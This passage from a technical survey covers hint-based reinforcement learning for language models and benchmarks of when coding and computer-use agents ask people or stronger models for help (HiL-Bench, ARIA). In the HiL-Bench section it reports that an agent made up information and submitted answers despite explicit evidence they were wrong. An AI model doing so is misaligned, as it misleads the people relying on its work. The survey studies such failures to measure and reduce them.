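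Suppose k = 4, and the model solves problem A once without help but never solves problem B.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts without a hint | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Correct attempts with a hint | No hint given | 2 of 4 |
| Advantages under ordinary GRPO | +1.73 if correct, −0.58 if wrong | 0 for every attempt |
| Advantages under Guide | +1.73 if correct, −0.58 if wrong | +1.73 if correct, −0.58 if wrong |

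Guide leaves problem A alone. For problem B, it puts all eight attempts into one group, so the two successes now produce a learning signal.

The model wrote those two solutions with the hint in view, but after training it will see only the problem. Guide therefore multiplies each token's advantage by an importance weight:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,\,o_{<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_t\mid q,\,h,\,o_{<t})}$$

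Here q is the problem, h the hint, o_t the token and o_{<t} the tokens before it. The denominator is the token's probability under the model that originally generated it, with the hint. The numerator is its probability under the current model, without the hint. Training changes the numerator, so the model learns to write the solution from the problem alone.

If a token had a probability of 0.6 with the hint and has 0.3 without it, its weight is 0.5. If its probability without the hint is only 0.006, its weight is 0.01. So the steps the model was least likely to find alone count least. Nath and colleagues partly offset this with a factor that boosts low-weight tokens relative to other tokens, and report modest gains from it in preliminary tests. They also removed GRPO's usual limit on these probability ratios, because training with the limit diverged after about 50 steps.

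### What Guide's theorem assumes

Nath and colleagues prove that, for a small enough update, Guide improves the expected success rate on unsolved problems more than ordinary GRPO does. They assume that hinted attempts have a positive average advantage within the combined group. This assumption is easy to satisfy because a single hinted success is enough when all the unhinted attempts have failed.

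The extra gain from a problem is proportional to

$$(1-p)^k\,\bar A\,p$$

where p is the chance of solving it without a hint and Ā is the average advantage of the hinted attempts. The first factor is the probability that the gate opens. The last means that the model gains nothing if it could never have produced the solution alone. With k = 8 and Ā held constant, the gain is largest at p = 1/9, and about 44 times smaller at p = 0.001. So the theorem promises most for problems that the model occasionally solves, and very little for those far beyond it.

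The proof also assumes that each problem has a single successful solution and ignores how learning from one problem affects another. The paper offers a second result, that hinting only after total failure is at least as good as always hinting, but the printed proof does not establish it. By the paper's own formulas, always hinting adds a further gain as long as hinted attempts keep a positive advantage, so the evidence for hinting only after total failure is experimental.

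### Guide's results

The main experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 94,000 maths problems. The scores below are averages over seven maths benchmarks, which the model took without hints.

| Training | Correct on one try (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 38.4 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 40.4 |
| GRPO | 49.3 |
| Guide, hint if all attempts fail | 51.0 |
| Guide, hint if under 25% succeed | 50.5 |
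| Guide, hint always | 41.0 |

Including a hint in every attempt eliminated most of what the model would have gained from training, which is a clear case of over-reliance. Because the model never practised without hints, the experiment does not show whether the harm came from hints on easy problems or from the lack of unhinted practice. Training with both hinted and unhinted attempts at every problem would separate the two explanations.

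Guide's lead over GRPO was 3.4 points with a 32-billion-parameter model, but only 0.3 points when the 7-billion-parameter model was allowed longer answers. In the latter comparison, Guide was 9 points ahead on one benchmark and 10 behind on another with just 30 problems, so small differences in the average are weak evidence that one method is better.

### ADHint: longer hints for harder problems

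Guide's gate is either open or shut. *ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the length of the hint. The hint is the opening of a stronger model's full solution, and the model being trained writes the rest. This resembles an action gate within an attempt, since the stronger model acts first and the model being trained then takes over.

The model makes eight attempts without a hint and then eight with one. The hint's share of the full solution is

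$$w=w_{max}\times(\text{failure rate without a hint})+\text{small random amount}$$

If w_max is 0.2 and six of the eight unhinted attempts fail, the hint is about 15% of the solution. Solutions in the main training set averaged 3,100 tokens, so the hint would be about 465 tokens. If all eight attempts fail, it would be about 620.

Zhang and colleagues tried four values of w_max on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

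| Maximum hint ratio | Single answer (%) | Average over eight sampled answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.5 | 57.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| 40% | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| 60% | 56.2 | 57.2 |

With hints at 20%, attempts earned an average reward of 0.5 to 0.7, so the model had both successes and failures to learn from. The team concludes that the opening of a solution is enough to steer the model towards sound reasoning. With longer hints, attempts succeed too easily, and a success is weaker evidence of the model's own reasoning.

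The 20% figure is not a general rule, since Zhang and colleagues used 40% for text-only maths, medical images and another model that reads images. They tested only four values, so the best maximum could lie elsewhere between 0% and 40%.

### When hinted successes crowd out the rest

Putting hinted and unhinted attempts into one group can itself cause over-reliance on hints. Suppose two of eight unhinted attempts and six of eight hinted ones succeed. Ordinary GRPO gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, so three quarters of the positive signal comes from hinted attempts. In a training run with this design, the reward for hinted attempts rose while the reward for unhinted ones collapsed, because the model was getting better at finishing solutions but worse at starting them.

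ADHint corrects for this by multiplying each positive advantage by the ratio of the overall success rate to the success rate for that kind of attempt. It multiplies each negative advantage by the inverse of that ratio.

| | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Without a hint (2 of 8 succeed) | +2 | −0.5 |
| With a hint (6 of 8 succeed) | +0.67 | −1.5 |

The two unhinted successes now contribute as much in total as the six hinted ones. But if all eight unhinted attempts fail, the formula sets their advantages to 0, and the model learns only from the hinted attempts at that problem. This protection against dependence on hints is therefore weakest on the hardest problems, where the hints are also longest.

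ADHint also trains the model to write the hint's tokens, with a gate that weights each token's update. The gate compares the model's uncertainty at that token with its average uncertainty over the text it wrote itself. A token gets full weight if the two are equal, and none if its uncertainty is less than half or more than double the average. The gate is meant to keep the model from copying text very unlike its own. Removing it lowered the single-answer score from 58.6% to 57.0%, the largest drop from removing any of the four parts the team tested.

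Returning to ordinary advantages lowered the score only to 57.7%, still above GRPO's 56.5%. That score is hard to reconcile with the collapse during training, unless the team scored an earlier version of the model, as it did for competing methods that crashed.

Two rival methods that use long hints, GHPO and HintGRPO, scored 51.8% and 43.7% on the same benchmarks, well below training without hints. On text-only maths, both beat GRPO by more than 3 points, and ADHint beat them by a further 2.4 points. Whether hints help seems to depend heavily on the task and on how the method uses them.

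### Measuring dependence on a hint

Xia and colleagues describe two hints for a model that fails to simplify an expression. One suggests factoring the left-hand side, which the model might have tried without help. The other gives the factorization, x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3), which is the critical step. Either hint may lead to a correct answer, but the second teaches the model less about what to do when it has no hint.

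They measure the difference with hint reliance, which for a solution τ is

$$\rho=\log\pi(\tau\mid q,h)-\log\pi(\tau\mid q)$$

A value near 0 means that the model was almost as likely to write the solution without the hint. If p_h is the success rate with the hint and ρ_c is the average reliance of the correct solutions, then the success rate without the hint is at least

$$p\ge p_h\,e^{-\rho_c}$$

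If a model succeeds 80% of the time with a hint, a reliance of 2 guarantees a success rate of at least 11% without it, while a reliance of 5 guarantees only 0.5%. The bound applies to the current model, so it does not prove that training on the solution will transfer.

HiLL trains a second model to write hints, rewarding hints that have low reliance and lead to a mix of successes and failures. Guide's importance weights address the same problem. Before the model has changed, the product of those weights over a whole solution is exactly e^{−ρ}, so Guide discounts the solutions that HiLL is designed to avoid producing.

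Another way to prevent dependence is to withdraw the hint. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) divides each reference solution into segments. The method reveals one more segment after a round in which every attempt fails, and removes one after a round in which any attempt succeeds. It keeps a hinted answer only if that answer receives a higher reward than every unhinted attempt, then trains the model to write it from the original problem alone.

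Hints can also be wrong. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) tested hints with deliberate errors and reports that performance degraded gracefully. It attributes this to the reward, which exposes cases where following the hint fails, and to partial hints, which leave the model to work out the rest.

### ComputerSD: a teacher signal for each step

*ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The state at each step includes the current screen and what the agent has done so far. A reward at the end shows whether the task succeeded, but not which of up to 30 actions helped.

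After each action, a model called the analyzer compares the screens before and after. It returns a score s for the step and written advice on what the agent should have done. The training program then computes how the advice changes the probability of each token the agent wrote:

$$\delta=\log\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{context, advice})-\log\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{context})$$

The teacher is the same model with the advice added to its prompt. The agent never acts with the advice in its own prompt, so it cannot learn to rely on it, as a model trained on hinted attempts can. Du and colleagues also tested the trained agents without the analyzer.

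Advice written after each action also fits the screen the agent reached. When the team fixed the advice in advance, success on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of real computer tasks, fell from 39.8% to 35.0%. A task often has several valid solutions, and fixed advice can penalise correct steps in a solution it doesn't cover.

Even relevant advice gives an unreliable signal. It lowered the probability of over 80% of the tokens in correct steps. ComputerSD therefore applies an update gate to each token:

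$$\gamma=\sigma(5\,s\,\delta)$$

Here σ is the same function as in OHP-RL's gate. Suppose s is 1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one. The teacher agrees with the score if it raises a token's probability in a correct step or lowers it in a wrong one. The table shows the weights when δ is 0.4 or −0.4, so the advice raises a token's probability by about half or lowers it by a third. It assumes that the reversed gate flips the sign inside σ, and that removing the gate gives every signal a weight of 1.

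| | ComputerSD's gate | All-or-nothing gate | Reversed gate | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if teacher and score agree | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Weight if they conflict | 0.12 | 0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Success on OSWorld-Verified (%) | 39.8 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 36.6 |

GRPO without a teacher signal reached 37.9%, so the teacher helped only with the right gate. A gate from earlier work, which weakens every negative shift whether or not the step was correct, reached 38.1%. Using the analyzer's scores as extra reward, without its advice, gave 37.4%.

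### What the reversed gate tests

ComputerSD's gate might help because it picks out the right signals, or merely because it weakens the teacher. The teacher's overall strength clearly matters, since making the teacher's term in the loss ten times larger cut the success rate to 35.6%, even with the gate in place.

Removing the gate does not distinguish between these explanations, because the gate's weight is close to 0.5 when δ is small, so removing it roughly doubles the teacher's signal. The all-or-nothing gate also doubles the small signals it keeps.

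The reversed gate uses the same range of weights but gives the large ones to signals that conflict with the score. If the proper gate helped only by weakening the teacher, the reversed gate should have done about as well. It scored 3.8 points lower, which is good evidence that the judgement of each step matters. The control is imperfect because the two gates pass the same total signal only if agreements and conflicts are equally common. In correct steps, most tokens conflict. An ungated run with half the teacher's strength would be a useful additional control.

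The benchmark has 361 tasks, so 3.8 points is about 14 tasks. Each score averages three evaluation runs, but the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. The differences among the three weaker versions are too small to rank them.

ComputerSD's overall lead over GRPO on this model came entirely from the 139 tasks in two categories that the team had held out of training, where it scored 27.5% and GRPO scored 21.6%. On the 222 tasks used in training, ComputerSD scored 47.5% and GRPO scored 48.2%. With a second model, already specialised in computer use, ComputerSD beat GRPO on both sets and scored 47.9% overall, compared with 43.8% for GRPO. The team compared the gates only on the first model.

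The gate depends on the analyzer, which was trained on judgements by Kimi K3, a stronger model. On 341 held-out steps, the analyzer's judgements matched Kimi K3's 85.3% of the time, up from 29.9% before training, though Kimi K3's judgements may themselves be wrong. The analyzer produces both the advice and the score, so if it misreads a screen, both can be wrong and the gate will give the bad signal a high weight. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the gate cannot fully fix this, and rely on the task reward and the teacher's small share of the loss to limit the damage. Taking the score from a separately trained model would make shared errors less likely.

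## Coding agents that must decide when to ask a person

A coding agent has to decide whether to interrupt someone with a question. One way to teach it is to treat asking as an action with a penalty in the reward. The agent then asks only when the answer is likely to increase its reward by more than the penalty, and the designer sets the penalty instead of a threshold on uncertainty.

### A price on each request

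Kolb, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication*, tried this in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where a learner follows instructions such as "go to the purple ball". At each step, a query gate decides whether the learner receives a short message from a trained guide. The learner trains by imitating an expert, and its loss is

$$L = L_{ce} + \lambda g$$

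Here L_ce is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the expert's action, g is 1 if the learner asks and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the penalty for asking.

Asking lowers the total loss only if the message reduces L_ce by more than λ. In the simpler of two tasks, λ was 0.3, so a message had to multiply the probability of the expert's action by more than e^0.3, or about 1.35. Once the learner gives that action a probability above 0.74 without a message, no message can lower the total loss, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In the harder task, λ was 0.05 and this threshold was 0.95. As the learner improves, asking therefore stops lowering the total loss in more and more states, without a preset schedule.

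The gate started open so that the learner could discover that the messages were useful. Requests began to fall after about 10 passes through the training data, and from the 50th pass the learner chose about 80% of its actions alone. Its success rate dipped while the gate was closing, probably because the policy had come to depend on the messages, and then recovered to almost 100%. The remaining requests came mostly in states where the message reduced the loss most. When Kolb and colleagues forced the gate open late in training, many runs did worse than with the gate closed. They suggest that the unexpected advice disrupted a policy that had adapted to working without it.

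A learner that has stopped asking may also fail to start again when it should. In *Ask-AC*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that copies each answer it receives and becomes less likely to ask in that state again. When they doubled the length of the pole it was balancing, without telling it, the agent rarely asked about the new situation and took a long time to recover. They then trained the agent to ask in states where the critic's predictions had become unstable, and it recovered much faster.

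### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

A coding agent may have the skill that Kolb's learner lacked but still need a fact that only its user knows. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, tests agents in this situation. The researchers took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and had trained annotators put three to five gaps into each, 1,131 in all.

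About 42% of the gaps are missing information. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" may not define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a question about countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones. The team kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it with all the answers supplied.

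Agents discover most gaps only while working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not inspect the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had full access. An agent therefore can't ask everything at the start and has to notice during the task when it is about to guess.

The agent asks questions through a tool that stands in for a person. Another language model compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". On a set of questions that people had labelled, this model had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it occasionally rejects a relevant question.

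### Ask-F1 and the price it implies

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with two measures. Precision is the share of its questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The table applies this to four agents working on a task with five gaps.

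| Questions asked | Relevant questions | Gaps resolved | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Ask-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 80 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 100 | 80 | 88.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 100 | 66.7 |

The agent that asks 50 questions resolves four times as many gaps as the one that asks a single good question, but it scores less than half as much. This scoring is deliberate, because asking 50 questions per task may take up more of a person's time than the agent saves.

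A correct solution requires all five answers, so only the last agent can complete the task, yet it scores lower than the third. If each relevant question resolves one gap, Ask-F1 equals 2R/(n + k), where R is the number of gaps resolved, n the number of questions and k the number of gaps. One more question then raises the expected score only if its chance of resolving a gap is more than half the current score. For the third agent, this threshold is 44%, so if one more question had a 40% chance of resolving the last gap, the agent would maximise its expected Ask-F1 by not asking, and would then fail the task. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts.

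Other scoring rules penalize questions differently. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the robot-training method of the same name, trains a household robot that can ask about its user's needs before acting. The robot's score is its accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, while one that asks once at every step and is always right scores 0.5. That ranking makes sense if mistakes do little harm, but not if the robot might throw away someone's medicine.

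### How often the models asked

According to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a leaderboard for the test, the prompt told agents that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask when they could not resolve something themselves, so the instructions were not the problem.

| Task type and model | Pass@3 with all information (%) | Pass@3 when it had to ask (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Ask-F1 (%) |
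|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
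| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task and guessed the rest, so it clearly asked too few. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task, but only about a third were relevant.

An agent that is fairly good at asking can still often fail, because missing one gap is enough to spoil a solution. Suppose Claude had a 61.2% chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others. It would resolve all four gaps of a typical database task in 14% of single attempts, and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That 36% is close to its actual pass rate of 39.3%. By the same arithmetic, a pass rate of 90% would require a recall of about 86%, even if the agent made no other mistakes.

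Agents also sometimes noticed a problem without asking about it. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify the failures. On database tasks with the asking tool available, Claude pursued the wrong goal or made up information in 20 of its failures. In 8 of those, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

Newer models have replaced all four. In the paper's extended results, GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all tasks with the asking tool and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27%, a difference too small to rank them. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 mostly in programming tasks, where it resolved 55% of the gaps, up from 27%, and solved 32% of the tasks, up from 1%.

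These tests put every model in the same simple software frame, whereas *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models inside commercial coding tools. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 solved 3%, partly because some tools discourage questions once the agent has started to write code. The researchers then added their own tool for asking questions and much stronger instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it did not ask. Codex then asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and its pass rate rose to 53%. Claude Code reached only 15% with its best instructions.

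So the same model can ask far too few questions or considerably more, depending on its instructions. However, every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, and an agent told to ask might bother its user with needless questions when a task has none.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. This claim is not a HiL-Bench result.

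### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning could improve a model's questions. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, separately on database and programming tasks, with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each domain. Ask-F1 is hard to train on directly because it gives one number at the end, so they split it into parts:

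- Each question that targets a gap earns 0.3.
- Each irrelevant or repeated question costs 0.1.
- At the end, the agent earns the share of the task's gaps that it found.

On a task with five gaps, the agent that asks 50 questions in the earlier table would earn −2.6, and the one that asks a single question would earn 0.5. The other two would tie at 2.0, so this reward penalizes extra questions less than Ask-F1 does. With four gaps, a question is worth asking if its chance of resolving a new gap is above about 15%.

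The paper describes a safeguard against agents that never ask questions. It sets the final reward to zero unless the agent has found at least one gap. As written, the safeguard changes nothing, because the share of gaps found is already zero in that case. The incentive to ask comes from the reward for well-aimed questions, since an agent that stays silent earns nothing.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post on the results, reports Ask-F1 gains of 28 points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. Pass rates also rose, although the reward did not depend on whether the final solution was correct. With 30 test tasks, each task counts for 3.3 points of the pass rate, so small changes in that rate mean little.

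Training on one domain also improved the model's questions in the other, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than rules specific to databases or code. But a habit of asking roughly four specific questions would also transfer, because both domains use the same asking tool and always have three to five gaps per task. Counting the trained model's questions on tasks with no gaps would help separate the two explanations, since a model that detects real gaps should ask almost none.

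### A person who is never wrong

HiL-Bench can detect agents that ask too little or ask needless questions, but not agents that rely too much on bad answers. Its simulated person never answers a relevant question wrongly, so an agent is not penalized for accepting every answer. In off-switch game terms, the person's error rate is zero, and the only drawback of a question is the burden of asking it.

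Real users misremember requirements or answer a slightly different question than the agent asked. The training reward wouldn't teach a model to cope with this, because a relevant question is rewarded whether or not the answer is good. Researchers could extend the work by making a known share of the answers wrong, in ways that the code or the database contradicts, and measuring how often the agent notices.

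### Ask Your Advisor: paying for a stronger model

A reward based on the final outcome does reflect bad answers. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide when a cheap language model, the executor, should consult an expensive one, the advisor. The executor was Gemini 3 Flash, set to reason briefly, and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length. The advisor reads the whole history of the task and recommends next steps, but the executor does all the work and may ignore the advice.

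A small separate program, ARIA, acts as the query gate. It makes a decision before each new instruction to the executor, when progress stalls, and just before the executor delivers its result. It can consult the advisor up to four times per task. ARIA doesn't use the executor's confidence, which is often a poor guide to its mistakes. It sees only three things:

- the stage of the work (four options)
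- whether the latest output shows an error, shows none, or does not exist yet (three options)
- whether the executor has already received advice on this task (two options)

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. For each state, ARIA learns the average return after consulting and after staying silent, and chooses the higher. The return from a decision onwards is

$$G = Y - \kappa N$$

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations from that point on, and κ is the price of each one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, κ was 0.029, so one solved task was worth about 34 consultations.

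Suppose that in some state the executor succeeds 45% of the time after advice and 40% without it, and never consults again. Consulting is then worth 0.45 − 0.029 = 0.421, which is more than 0.40, so ARIA consults. If advice raised success only to 42%, consulting would be worth 0.391 and ARIA would not consult. Misleading advice lowers the success rate after consulting, so the gate also learns how good the adviser is in each kind of state, whereas the uncertainty threshold in ASK had to be tuned again for each adviser. But with only 24 states, ARIA cannot distinguish good advice from bad within a state.

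Sowietzki and colleagues trained ARIA on 20 to 50 tasks per benchmark, with several attempts at each, and tested it on different tasks. The other two benchmarks cover work in a computer terminal and customer service for a telecom company. Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent, then the cost of running the test set in US dollars.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench Telecom |
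|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0 / 11.48 | 21.3 / 9.76 | 72.5 / 5.07 |
| Advisor does all the work | 62.0 / 45.90 | 51.3 / 60.99 | 98.3 / 22.50 |
| Choose one model before starting (RouteLLM) | 30.0 / 25.03 | 28.0 / 21.66 | 88.3 / 9.61 |
| Executor's own system decides when to consult | 29.3 / 15.77 | 30.0 / 18.47 | 87.5 / 6.16 |
| Consult at random | 28.0 / 17.33 | 30.7 / 22.25 | 85.8 / 8.24 |
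| Consult at every chance, up to four times | 34.0 / 21.39 | 35.3 / 27.94 | 87.5 / 9.01 |
| Fixed rule: start, end and when stuck | 41.3 / 21.50 | 34.7 / 27.47 | 83.3 / 7.13 |
| ARIA | 48.0 / 22.09 | 34.7 / 24.93 | 93.3 / 7.77 |

On SWE-bench, ARIA closed 68% of the gap between the two models at 48% of the advisor's cost. When the executor's own system decided whether to consult the advisor, it did so only 0.41 times per task, and usually late, like the agents in HiL-Bench that rarely asked.

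The comparison with random consulting is the best evidence that timing matters. On SWE-bench, random consulting used 2.53 consultations per task and ARIA used 2.78, but ARIA's solve rate was 20 points higher. ARIA's lead over the fixed rule is less certain. On SWE-bench, the lead was 10 of 150 attempts, and on Terminal-Bench the two tied, although ARIA cost less.

Some of the benefit may come from a second attempt rather than from the advice. If the advisor objects just before delivery, the executor gets an extra round of revision, and over half of ARIA's consultations on SWE-bench came at that stage. An executor that consults at every chance often uses up its four consultations before then. Raising its limit to ten increased its success from 34.0% to 54.7%, with nearly twice as many consultations as ARIA. Testing an executor that always gets the extra round but no advice would show how much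 the second attempt contributes.

Sowietzki and colleagues also raised the penalty for consulting on SWE-bench, recalculating ARIA's decisions from the old training runs without collecting new ones. At 3.5 times the original penalty, consultations fell to 2.03 per task and success fell to 34.0%. Under ARIA's formula, that policy scores 0.340 − 0.103 × 2.03 = 0.13, less than the 0.18 that the executor scores alone. Retraining with the higher penalty might produce a better policy.

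Consulting at the right time does not ensure that the executor uses the advice. A language model classified ignored advice as the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench, and the team checked a sample of its classifications against human ones. This under-use occurs after the agent has received the answer, so a better query gate cannot prevent it. Sowietzki and colleagues point to SWE-Protégé, a method that trains the smaller model both to recognise when it needs an expert and to act on the expert's advice.
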